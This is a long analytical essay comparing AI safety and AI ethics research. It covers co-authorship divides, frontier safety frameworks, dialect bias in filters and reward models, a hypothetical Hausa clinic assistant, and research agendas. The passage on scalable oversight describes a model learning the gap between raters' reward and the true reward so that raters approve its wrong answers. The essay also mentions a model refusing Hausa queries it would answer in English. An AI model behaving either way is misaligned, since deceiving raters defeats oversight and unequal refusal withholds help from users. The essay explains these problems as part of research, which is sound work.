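Safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%

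Ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%

Overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

Each link between the camps lowers both camps' separate figures but counts only once in the overall figure. The 83.1% figure is high, because about half the links would have stayed within one camp if the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen partners at random.

The 83.1% figure is hard to interpret because 51% of the authors are mixed. The three percentages fit together exactly if every link joins people who belong to one camp or the other, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left the mixed authors out or assigned them to a side. They do not say which. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot have written one with someone who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would be on both records. The links between camps must therefore come from authors with somewhat mixed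 records, and the result depends on how the calculation sorted them. The separation is probably real, but 83.1% is not a precise measure of it.

Some of the other evidence for a divide is weaker. A chain of five links or fewer connects 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, which suggests that ethics researchers often work in small, scattered groups. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the camps, but they still lie on 86.4% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few people has nothing to do with the split between safety and ethics.

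Co-authorship also cannot show which harms researchers study, since someone who writes only with safety colleagues may still test chatbots for racism. But co-authorship might help explain the difference in methods, because researchers who have never worked with people who interview patients or audit employers are less likely to start doing such interviews or audits themselves.

### What a broader definition changes

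Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller for the 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. The teams mostly agreed about ethics, with 81% of the papers that one team labeled ethics getting the same label from the other. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled safety, Silva and Oduro labeled only 27% safety. They labeled 31% reliability, 32% general machine learning and 10% ethics. For example, one team could label a method that keeps a robot cautious while it learns as safety research, and the other could label it as general machine learning.

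The definition of safety also affects how fast safety research seems to have grown. Silva and Oduro classify a study of how to fool an image classifier as reliability research, but a study of how to fool a language model as safety research. A researcher who moved from image classifiers to chatbots would therefore have begun to count as a safety researcher without changing her purpose. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched papers at leading machine-learning and language conferences for a much wider range of words, including "risk", "threat" and "adversarial attack". By their count, safety already made up about 9% of papers in 2022, and about 12% in 2025. Safety research has grown under both definitions, but it appears to have started from almost nothing only under the narrower one.

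Chalkidis and Søgaard also seem to contradict the claim that safety researchers neglect discrimination. They count discrimination and hate speech as a safety topic and find that it is one of the two most common, along with false information. But they searched for general fairness and toxicity terms, not terms about race. Their fairness terms include "representation", which in machine learning usually means how a network encodes data. They used narrower terms for research papers but did not check the matches by hand, so the topic may be less common than it appears.

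Even an accurate count of papers on hate speech would not show which harms researchers study, because it would include papers on filters that penalise Black users. Safety researchers can publish many papers on offensive language while rarely studying how their own tools affect the people those tools are meant to protect.

*Brainrot* mainly criticizes the neglect of other harms, namely addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills through reliance on AI. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, including commercial incentives and the difficulty of identifying some harms. An insult is visible in a single answer, for example, while the loss of a skill takes months to show. They present these reasons as their perception, not as findings. If they are right, researchers neglect slow harms regardless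 of who suffers them. Counting papers cannot distinguish this explanation from the one based on Wynter's theory.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used one of the broadest definitions. They searched for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential papers. They selected 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, from nearly 2,800 results and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a car's camera that misreads a sign in heavy rain. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the papers on extinction. They concluded that people are wrong to equate safety research with existential risk. Their search ended in November 2023, before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro measured, but the 28 papers on catastrophic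 topics support the same conclusion for the years up to 2025.

This broader field is still mostly about engineering, and none of the eight types is defined by who gets hurt. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose results applied only to a very particular use, which could exclude a study of one hospital's software. Widening the definition of safety can therefore add thousands of papers about unreliable machines without adding research on the people the critics have in mind.

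| Study | Papers on safety, ethics or both | How it classes research on bias | How it classes research on robust image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | 6,408 | Ethics, with some exceptions | Reliability |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 | Ethics | Safety |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 | Safety, if the search terms find it | Safety |
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 | Safety | Mostly outside the study, which covers generative AI |
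| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Over 2,000 in 2025 | Safety | Safety, if the abstract mentions attacks or risks |

The finding that safety papers almost never mention race applies only to the narrow definition of safety, and nobody has properly tested it under a broad one. Silva and Oduro plan to release their data so that others can count the reliability papers as safety papers. But they did not record how the reliability papers treat race, so anyone testing the finding under a broad definition would have to reread them.

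The finding of a shortage of research on people and on systems in use depends less on the definition. Silva and Oduro found this shortage when they applied a narrow definition to conference papers, and Strauss and colleagues found a similar one when they applied a broad definition to company research. The shortage also matters more for the critics' argument. Researchers can add the word "race" to their abstracts without talking to anyone their systems affect, but to learn what happened to a hospital's patients, they have to study more than the model.

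Ethics researchers also neglect much of what decolonial scholars care about. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 58 were mainly about labour and data work, 42 about the Global South and decolonial perspectives, and 27 about surveillance and policing. Together these make up 3% of the ethics papers and are far outnumbered by the 949 papers on privacy. A funder who moved money from safety to ethics without specifying the subject would probably fund more research on privacy and fair algorithms, but very little on the workers who label the data.

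## Whether the framing changes what evaluations test

Research papers influence AI products slowly and indirectly, but a bad test result can stop a release. If the critics' framing has practical effects, it should therefore change what developers and their customers test.

Suppose a health ministry in West Africa buys access to a foreign company's language model and puts it on tablets in 400 rural clinics. A health worker describes the patient in Hausa, and the model suggests questions and treatments and advises whether to send the patient to hospital. One boy has a stiff neck, and his mother says he has *zazzabi*, the Hausa word for fever, which people also use for malaria. If the model takes the word to mean malaria, it may recommend malaria drugs for a child with meningitis. The tests that the developer and the ministry have run determine whether anyone discovers this weakness before he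 goes home.

### Frontier frameworks and discrimination

The developer's frontier safety framework would probably not catch the mistake. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve frameworks as of December 2025, shows that only NVIDIA's and Cohere's list discrimination as a risk. These two are among the three frameworks without capability thresholds, so no developer in the comparison had set a level of discrimination at which it promised to act. Some policies have changed since then. For example, the comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists versions up to 3.4.

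Companies can reply that they wrote these frameworks for catastrophes and check for discrimination elsewhere. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislators now draw on these frameworks. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. That requirement does not cover an assistant that misdiagnoses patients one at a time.

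NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists "at-scale discrimination" alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and manipulation. Whether NVIDIA's ethics committee reviews a product depends on the risk class that staff assign when they design it, although Silva and Oduro present the review as a consequence of this listing. Staff score the product's intended use, capabilities and autonomy from 1 to 5, and the highest score determines the class. Health care scores 3, for example, and a model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities scores 5, which sends it to the committee. A general-purpose clinic assistant would therefore be reviewed even if it treated everyone equally, and a narrow tool for ranking job applicants could avoid review however badly it discriminated.

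Staff also score each hazard, up to a maximum of 64:

frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Suppose the assistant regularly gives worse advice to patients from one district, and some die. Frequency scores 4 because the error is common, and duration scores 2 because death is permanent. But gradual harm scores only 0.5 for speed of onset. Detectability scores 1 because the pattern is hard to spot, and predictability scores 0.5 because the harm is localised. The total is:

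4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 0.5) = 15

If the same deaths came suddenly and struck patients at random, onset and predictability would each score 2:

4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 48

Another assessor might read "localised" differently, but any gradual harm scores lower under this formula. Discrimination is usually gradual and concentrated in particular groups, so NVIDIA's scale tends to rank it low even though it is on the company's list. Simkin and colleagues name two public tests for biased language but don't set a score that would block a release. NVIDIA said in August 2025 that it was not developing frontier models, so the list may not yet have affected a product.

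Cohere (2025), a company that sells language models to businesses, gives discrimination much more weight. Its framework rates several possible harms by likelihood and severity. A model that summarises job applications in a discriminatory way scores high on both, while Cohere considers malicious uses such as writing malware unlikely among its customers. The framework also counts unequal refusal as a harm, such as when a model declines to summarise non-English applications more often than English ones. If a clinic's AI assistant answered questions about drug doses in English but refused them in Hausa, that would count as a harm too, even though each refusal might look cautious.

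Cohere considers a model ready for release when tests show no significant decline from earlier versions. Worse discrimination could therefore delay a release, but a model that discriminates as much as its predecessor would pass. If the tests can detect only drops of two points or more, five versions in a row could each lose one point without failing. BOLD, the public bias test that Cohere gives as an example, uses English text, so it would not measure bias in Hausa.

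Cohere's stated reasons include the needs of its business customers, who may have legal duties not to discriminate. It also considers research on catastrophic risks immature and prefers to concentrate on risks that people can measure or observe today. Cohere wrote this in February 2025, before the breach of Hugging Face, and its argument is now weaker for cyberattacks. Cohere's text and NVIDIA's appear to be the latest versions. Cohere's reasons have little to do with coloniality, which suggests that anti-discrimination law and paying customers can reorder a company's priorities even if the company accepts no theory about colonialism.

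### Capability, interaction and systemic impact

Decolonial scholarship has a more direct link to the design of tests. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proposed testing AI at three layers. One of them, William Isaac, had co-written *Decolonial AI*, which the paper cites among the research that identified the gap they wanted to close.

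At the capability layer, evaluators test the model and its components. They might ask the model in Hausa whether fever and a stiff neck suggest malaria or meningitis. At the human interaction layer, they study how people use the system, including whether the health worker mentions the stiff neck, understands the advice and follows it. At the systemic impact layer, they look at what changes around the system. More children with meningitis might reach hospital in time, or needless referrals might fill the beds. Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers, and evaluators can work on all three at once.

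They also collected the evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Three-quarters tested only text, and few looked at users or at wider effects. Even where there were many tests, they covered a narrow range. Of 83 evaluations of stereotyping and similar harms, 17% dealt with binary gender and occupation, such as whether a model assumes that nurses are women. Few considered disability, age, religion, nationality or class.

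Researchers have since produced medical evaluations at every layer. For AfriMed-QA, people from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries contributed about 15,000 questions, which test whether models know the medicine that African doctors need. The questions are in English, though, so a good score would not show whether a model understands *zazzabi*.

A British experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues shows why testing a model's knowledge is not enough. They gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some of the people using the models left out important details, and others did not recognise the right suggestion among several. Trained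 health workers would probably do better than these participants.

OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, studied 39,849 patient visits in 2025. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The recoveries that patients reported did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two groups. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, and staff who keep records in English are an easier case than a village clinic that works in Hausa. Even so, the study shows that a developer can measure patient outcomes in ordinary clinics.

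### Testing for more than one right answer

Recent work on pluralist evaluation challenges the assumption, built into most benchmarks, that each question has one correct answer. That assumption suits arithmetic better than questions about family life. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) argues that evaluators should describe the range of values a model expresses instead of ruling on which values it ought to have. She also traces "Machine–Society–Human loops", in which models, people and institutions keep changing one another. In the clinics, for example, workers might learn to describe symptoms in the words the assistant handles best, and the ministry might then rewrite its forms to match.

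Johnson's World Values Benchmark turns questions from an international opinion survey into prompts. It words each question in several ways, because a small change can alter a model's answer, and then compares the spread of the model's answers with the spread in each country. Johnson measures the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence. One form of this measure sums p × ln(p / q) over all the answers, where p is the share of people who choose an answer and q is the probability that the model gives it.

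Suppose 70% of people in a country think that a husband should be present when a doctor examines his wife, and 30% do not. If a model gives the majority's answer 95% of the time, the divergence is:

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.95) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) ≈ 0.32

A model that gives each answer half the time scores 0.08, so it is closer to the population. A benchmark that treated the majority's view as correct would have scored the first model higher. The new measure therefore detects a problem with alignment training, which can make a majority's preference nearly universal in a model's answers.

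One of the survey's questions asks whether people would object to homosexual neighbours. Johnson found that the model's answers were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. She presents the benchmark as a description, and the result does not mean that developers should make a model match its users' prejudices. A ministry would still have to decide how to use it. It might accept local views on who should be in the room, but reject them if they led the assistant to shame a patient with HIV. A national average for Nigeria would also combine Hausa speakers with Yoruba and Igbo speakers, who may disagree with them. Her benchmark results come from Google's PaLM, a model from 2022, so they are weak evidence about the models a ministry could buy today.

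### When safety measures cause harm

Developers use toxicity filters to remove abusive text from training data or from a model's answers. A filter learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can also learn the labellers' misunderstandings. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues studied filters trained on widely used collections of tweets. The filters were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or if its writer identified as African American. When the researchers told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers marked fewer of these tweets as offensive, so better instructions could reduce this bias.

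Filtering can also damage the model itself. Albert Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that several methods of making models less toxic reduced their ability to handle African American English more than white Americans' English. In 2025 Joel Mire and colleagues examined reward models, which score possible answers during RLHF. These models matched human preferences about 4% less often when the text was in African American English, and they often gave it lower scores. Training on such scores could teach an assistant to treat a Black user's ordinary speech as a mistake. Silva and Oduro found that such work appears as ethics research, so a safety team that reads only safety research could easily miss it.

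Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested for prejudice that a filter would miss. They showed models statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speakers. The models linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the statement was the only evidence, the models convicted these speakers in 68.7% of cases, compared with 62.1% for speakers of standard English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty for speakers of African American English 27.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for speakers of standard English.

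When Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about Black people, models trained with human feedback gave much more positive answers. That training had improved what the models said about race but had not removed the prejudice that dialect triggered. These models would pass a safety test that checks only for racist statements.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain their results. But in 2025, Minh Duc Bui and colleagues tested newer models with seven German dialects, including Bavarian, and found that every model linked dialect speakers with negative traits and that this affected its decisions. Most Bavarian speakers are white, so racism cannot explain all dialect prejudice. Both studies predate the models of 2026, in which the prejudice may be weaker or only better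 hidden.

The ministry should therefore test more than standard Hausa, which is based on the speech of Kano. People in Sokoto and much of Niger speak differently, and many people leave out the hooked letters ɓ, ɗ and ƙ when they type on a phone. The ministry could write the same 200 cases in several varieties and compare the advice. It should include cases about childbirth and sexually transmitted infections, because a filter might treat ordinary words for body parts as obscene and block the question.

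### Safety across languages

Government institutes have begun to check whether safeguards work outside English. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, participants from nine members of an international network, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union, tested two openly available models in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as violent crime, fraud and privacy, and people and language models judged the answers. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, but the difference depended on the type of harm. Kiswahili was the only sub-Saharan African language tested.

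The automated judges were also less reliable in some languages, which can hide the very gap that evaluators are looking for. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are unsafe in English and 20% are unsafe in Hausa. The judge catches 95% of the unsafe English answers but only 70% of the unsafe Hausa ones, and in both languages it wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers. It will report these rates:

English: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%

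Hausa: 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 18%

The measured difference is 4 points, but the real difference is 10. To correct the measurement, the ministry would need Hausa-speaking clinicians to check a sample of the answers, including some the judge had passed. A bilingual engineer could check the grammar but might not notice a dangerous dose.

People who put catastrophic risk first also have a reason to test safeguards in other languages, even if they reject everything decolonial scholars say about power, because the same safeguards are meant to prevent serious misuse.

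### Three tests of the clinic assistant

A dangerous-capability test measures whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The ministry benefits from this test because its hospitals could be a target. But the child with meningitis is in danger because the assistant lacks the knowledge needed to help, which the test does not measure.

A language and user study would start with the Hausa cases and then observe health workers using the assistant. Suppose it recognises 95% of emergencies from English descriptions and 88% from Hausa ones. Workers mention the crucial symptom in 80% of emergencies and follow correct advice 85% of the time. If they send a patient to hospital only when the assistant tells them to, the share of emergencies that reach hospital is:

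0.88 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 60%

If workers without the assistant sent 65% of emergencies to hospital, the ministry would have bought a product that scored 95% in English and made care worse. The study would also show where to intervene, because perfect Hausa would raise the rate with the assistant from 60% to only 68%, while a checklist that made workers mention every crucial symptom would raise it to 75%.

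A good evaluation result still would not show what happens if the supplier doubles its price or withdraws. Sadki (2026), who runs a health-training foundation in Geneva, argues in *You cannot download a data centre* that sovereignty for a health ministry consists of the abilities to choose, to leave and to judge. A dependence audit could test these abilities with four checks.

The auditors would begin with inspection, asking whether the ministry can see the error records, test each new version before it reaches the clinics, and learn when the developer has changed the model. To check correction, they could report the *zazzabi* mistake and count the days until the assistant stops making it, since a contract that promises "support" is of little use if the repair arrives after the meningitis season.

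Switching cost is easier to express in money. Suppose the ministry pays $300,000 a year, and moving to another supplier would cost $900,000 for new tests, software and staff training. Spread over a three-year contract, the move would add $300,000 a year, so the present supplier could almost double its price before an equally good rival charging $300,000 became cheaper.

The ministry needs to test how clinics would cope if the assistant were withdrawn. It could switch the assistant off in 20 clinics for a week and see how well the workers manage. If they used to send 65% of emergencies to hospital and now send only 55%, they have lost skills that no contract can restore quickly. Sadki thinks most developing countries can still achieve independence in models, which they can download, but not in hardware. A downloaded model would protect the ministry if the developer cut off access, but the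 ministry would still need somewhere to run it, and renting foreign computers would bring back part of the dependence.

| Test | Would find | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Bad medical advice, unequal treatment, loss of access |
| Language and user study | Misread Hausa, dialect gaps, unsafe refusals, advice that workers ignore | Help with weapons, slow loss of skills, a supplier's power over price |
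| Dependence audit | Slow repairs, hidden changes, high switching costs, clinics that cannot manage alone | Whether the advice is any good |

A ministry could pass the dependence audit with a bad model that it fully controls, but patients would be worse off than with a good model that it rents, so it also needs the user study. Neither the audit nor the study would show whether someone could use the model to design a pathogen. A ministry probably cannot test that alone, so it depends on developers or specialised institutes.

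### Can justice and dependence be measured?

Sceptics object that justice and dependence are too vague to measure, because honest people can disagree about whether the same clinic is fair. A threshold for weapons, by contrast, describes a task that a model can or cannot help with.

Their disagreement can be mathematical as well as political. Suppose the assistant identifies 90% of the seriously ill children and correctly clears 90% of the others, in both town and country. In the countryside, 20% of the children it sees are seriously ill, compared with 5% in town. Among the children it sends to hospital, 69% of those from the countryside need to go, compared with 32% of those from town. The assistant is equally accurate for both groups, yet a journey from town is more than twice as likely to be unnecessary. Changing the cut-off for one group could make those odds equal, but the assistant would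 then catch a different share of sick children in each place, and statistics can't determine which kind of equality matters more.

Cost is another part of the objection. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 60% in the emergencies that reach hospital, a study needs about this many emergencies in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

If 2% of visits are emergencies, comparing two groups would take 147,000 visits. 400 clinics with 30 patients a day would reach that in less than two weeks, though it might take twice as many visits because patients at the same clinic resemble one another. It would be harder to find out afterwards which patients had really been emergencies. A health ministry or a company that sells to one could do this, but a small charity could not.

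The objection is also weaker than it seems, because developers already rely on judgement for catastrophic risks. *Common Elements* quotes Microsoft as using "qualitative capability thresholds" because the science is still developing. Cohere reverses the objection, arguing that discrimination is well studied while the evidence on biological risk is immature. Its argument is strongest for hiring, where a researcher can change the name on an application and see whether the result changes. Nobody can run such a simple experiment on an engineered pandemic. If poor measurement were a reason to leave a risk out of a framework, developers would also have to remove some of the risks they already include.

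The ministry can measure parts of justice and dependence, such as how many emergencies are missed in each dialect, how many days pass before a repair, and how many patients are treated during a withdrawal drill. Weidinger and colleagues argue that every evaluation combines technical and normative decisions, since someone must choose what to test and what result is good enough. That applies to a weapons threshold as much as to a fairness test, and publishing these choices lets other people challenge them.

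The sceptics are right that once a contract depends on a score, people will work to raise the score. A supplier could tune its model to the ministry's 200 Hausa cases without improving anything else, so the ministry should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. Chen's warning that an audit can end up protecting a system people want removed also applies. If the ministry installed the assistant so that it could dismiss nurses, equal accuracy across dialects would not address the objections of nurses or patients. They need a vote or a veto on that decision, and better statistics can only help them use it.

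### Additions, priorities and authority

Most of these changes add tests and leave the decision to release a model with the developer.

| Change | Adds a test or hazard | Changes priorities | Changes who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA names discrimination | Yes | No sign of it | No |
| Cohere rates discrimination high | Yes | On paper; a delayed release would confirm it | No, its chief scientist has the final say |
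| African medical schools contribute questions | Yes | Not by itself | Over the questions, not over release |
| World Values Benchmark | Yes | No sign of it | No |
| Dialect tests of filters and reward models | Yes | Only if a developer delays a release or retrains | No |
| Joint tests across languages | Yes | Some public institutes gave staff time to it | Over the tests, not over release |
| A ministry makes payment depend on the Hausa study and the withdrawal drill | Yes | Yes | Yes, over use in its own clinics |

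Google provides the clearest evidence that better ideas about evaluation do not necessarily change what triggers action. Its researchers, including a decolonial scholar, described the three layers in 2023, but its 2026 frontier framework still relies on capability thresholds. Google may apply the other two layers in its wider work on responsibility, but it has not published comparable rules for when they would trigger new safeguards.

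The last row of the table is hypothetical, but it does not require the AI industry to agree about coloniality or the meaning of safety, because a customer can write its own tests into a contract. A large ministry, or several buying together, could refuse to deploy a model that fails in Hausa, and the developer would then have to decide whether the sale was worth fixing the model for. This would give the ministry authority over where the model could be used, although the developer would keep its authority over the model itself.

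Patients would not automatically gain the power to decide. A ministry might accept a high rate of missed emergencies in a district that votes for the opposition, or hide the results of the drill. Health workers and patients would have that power only if they could see the results and suspend the assistant themselves. The boy's mother can help choose the rule without knowing how the model works, because she can say whether a wasted journey to hospital is worse than being sent home with the wrong tablets.

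## Whether the framing changes research agendas and who sets them

Research agendas list the problems that researchers and funders want people to work on, so they influence what customers and regulators can demand years later. A health ministry, for example, can demand a test only after someone has developed it. If the critics' framing affects more than vocabulary, it should change these agendas, their funding or who writes them.

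### Four agendas compared

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. A committee of eight had prepared a draft, which participants revised over several rounds of comments. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers ways to assess risks, build reliable systems, and monitor and correct them after release. It leaves out policy research, although it describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient.

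Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, also from 2025, has a narrower purpose. Its Alignment Science team wants to prevent catastrophes such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. Team members listed open problems they considered important, looking for research that people could do now and that AI developers would find useful later. They say the list is incomplete and call it a tasting menu.

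*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes 15 projects that treat AI as part of a larger system of people and institutions. Seven are about governance, five about understanding AI systems, and three about AI's effects on society. Most of the ideas came from a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, where people looked for work that both AI safety and AI ethics researchers could support.

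Segun and colleagues addressed their five-point plan to African governments, funders and universities. They want policy based on the human rights of the people most vulnerable to harm, an African AI safety institute, and public education about AI. They also want an annual African Union forum and a warning system for fake content and organised manipulation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.

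| Item | Singapore Consensus (2025) | Anthropic | Curtis and colleagues | Segun and colleagues | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of what models can do | Yes | Yes | Evaluation frameworks | A task for the institute | Overlap |
| Monitoring and control | Yes | Yes | Designs that people can review | — | Overlap |
| Effects on society | Forecasts and field tests | Tests that track real-world impact | Effects of social media and chatbots | Risks within Africa | Overlap |
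| Preparing for failures | Societal resilience | — | Studies of accidents | Warning system | Overlap |
| Benchmarks in 25+ African languages | — | — | — | Yes | Addition |
| Public education | — | — | Yes | Yes | Addition |
| Liability and legal safeguards | — | — | Yes | Yes | Addition |
| Feedback from affected groups before release | — | — | Yes, required | Community participation | Would displace some of developers' authority |
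| An African institute | — | — | — | Yes | Would compete for staff, computing power and public money |
| An African Union forum | — | — | — | Yes | Would displace some separate deals with companies |

A dash means that the agenda gives the item no heading of its own, though the text may mention it.

Researchers can study the same topic but look for different things. Both Anthropic and Curtis and colleagues want to know what happens inside a model. Anthropic's team would check whether a well-behaved model behaves well for the right reasons. Curtis and colleagues would also look for signs that a model relies on characteristics such as race, and they would judge a method partly by whether it helps people make better decisions.

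A deeper disagreement is about what it means to supervise a model correctly. Anthropic's team wants research on "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers train a model on a reward R, such as human raters' verdicts on its answers. R sometimes differs from the true reward R\*, which is high only when an answer is right. A capable model can learn the difference, R − R\*, and produce wrong answers that raters approve. Researchers therefore look for a reward R′ that is closer to R\*.

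For a mathematical proof, R\* is clear, because the proof is either valid or invalid. But if the model advises a district on how to share a river between herders and farmers, both groups may know exactly what they want and still disagree. There are then two candidates for R\*, and more accurate raters cannot resolve the disagreement. Curtis and colleagues point out that no formula can settle who has a say, how to measure what people want, or how to combine the answers. They would use formulas only alongside institutions in which people can negotiate, and they suggest that some groups might hold a veto.

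Here the critics' framing changes the research problem instead of adding another one. Anthropic's problem still remains, because both the herders and the farmers lose if the model misleads the district about how much water the river carries.

### What the additions would cost

Whether a new item displaces anything depends on who pays for it. Suppose that each African language needs 2,000 test questions and that writing and checking a question costs $7. The benchmarks would then cost:

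25 × 2,000 × $7 = $350,000

Paying a speaker of the language $1 to judge each answer would add $50,000 for every version of a model, or $1 million a year for 20 versions. A large AI company could afford this without dropping any other work, so paying would be weak evidence of its priorities. An African institute with $3 million a year would spend a third of its budget on judging, leaving less for testing frontier models, which Segun and colleagues also want it to do.

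The plan's warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation in real time across social media, messaging services and radio, including in languages that companies rarely monitor, such as Oromo. Journalists and local peacebuilders would also get its warnings. But a government that can search messages for incitement can also search them for criticism of the president. The plan's first point, on human rights, therefore has to limit its fourth, the warning system. A country that built the system before it had legal safeguards could make its citizens less safe.

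The proposed forum is less new, since the African Union's 2024 AI strategy had already called for an annual conference on AI safety and security, and for experts to study AI's effects on peace. Segun and colleagues would give the forum a mandate of at least ten years, an annual report on incidents and gaps in the rules, and the job of negotiating with technology companies. National governments are further behind. In an index that Segun and colleagues cite, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and only Kenya had activity by lawmakers, government agencies and outside groups alike. Data collection for the index ended in November 2023, so it omits later work such as South Africa's 2024 policy framework.

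In their research agenda, Curtis and colleagues left out proposals that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. They also dropped ideas with little support and ideas that nobody was available to write up. Requiring new research is sensible for researchers, but it excludes the proposals that would most directly change who decides, such as a law that lets a citizens' assembly stop an AI release. A study of how these assemblies reach agreement would still qualify.

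Curtis and colleagues partly make up for this. They want trials in which citizens have real power over AI decisions, to avoid what they call "democracy washing". They also think regulators will probably have to require companies to consult affected groups before deployment, because few companies will do so voluntarily.

### How the Singapore agenda changed in a year

The organisers in Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, after a year of argument and accidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds societal resilience to the three main areas of 2025. This means preparing society for the failures and misuse that safeguards do not prevent. Its priorities include child sexual abuse material, "nudification" (turning photographs of people into fake nudes) and harm to users' mental health. For mental health, the contributors recommend real-world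 trials and gradual release, as with new medicines.

These are present harms to ordinary people, so the list has moved closer to the critics' priorities. But part of the change is rearrangement. The 2025 edition already had sections on resilience and on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, which took up 3 of its 24 pages on research (about 13%). The new chapter takes up 6 of 34 (about 18%). Some of the extra space goes to infrastructure for AI agents, which few of the critics had asked for. Page counts are a crude measure of priority, and only budgets could show whether funding moved too.

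The contributors attribute the new chapter to the growing number of incidents and do not credit the critics, although Kamala Harris and others had warned about sexual deepfakes years earlier. The critics may have made contributors quicker to see such incidents as safety problems, but the stated reasons do not confirm this. The contributors come close to Lazar and Nelson's argument in one passage, where they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers are held accountable and have stronger incentives to use them.

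The people in charge changed less than the list did. In both years every member of the steering group worked at an organisation in Canada, China, Singapore or the United States. The group grew from 8 members to 14, and one new member came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. In 2025 no contributor listed an African institution as an affiliation. In 2026 the contributors included Stephanie Kasaon, who had co-written the African agenda with Segun. She could comment on the draft but, unlike the Forum, had no place on the steering group.

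The 2026 priorities also raise again the conflict between Varshney's demand for open models and preventing catastrophes. The contributors estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They want developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data and to find ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models so that later users cannot restore it. But Segun and colleagues give a practical reason to keep models adaptable, since they expect models retuned on local data to be more accurate and less biased.

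A precise filter could satisfy everyone by removing instructions for making a weapon and leaving the rest of the model adaptable, but a crude one could remove useful medical knowledge too. Anthrax can be used as a biological weapon, but it also caused a large outbreak in Zambia in 2023, and a rural clinic there needs a model that recognises the disease. Researchers who work on these filters should therefore test whether models can still help doctors, in addition to testing whether the dangerous knowledge is gone.

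### Institutes that changed their names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The critics had asked for more work on bias, so they are very unlikely to have caused the change. More likely, the government wanted good relations with Washington and investment from AI companies. The announcement came less than a month after Donald Trump returned to office and three days after Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

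The new name may have changed the institute's work less than it seemed to. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute grew out of the government's £100 million taskforce, and in 2025 it reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 it offered up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, which covers AI's effects on the institutions and infrastructure people depend on. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research with foreign, corporate and charitable partners. Because the two programmes had different partners, the figures do not prove that the institute moved money from one subject to the other.

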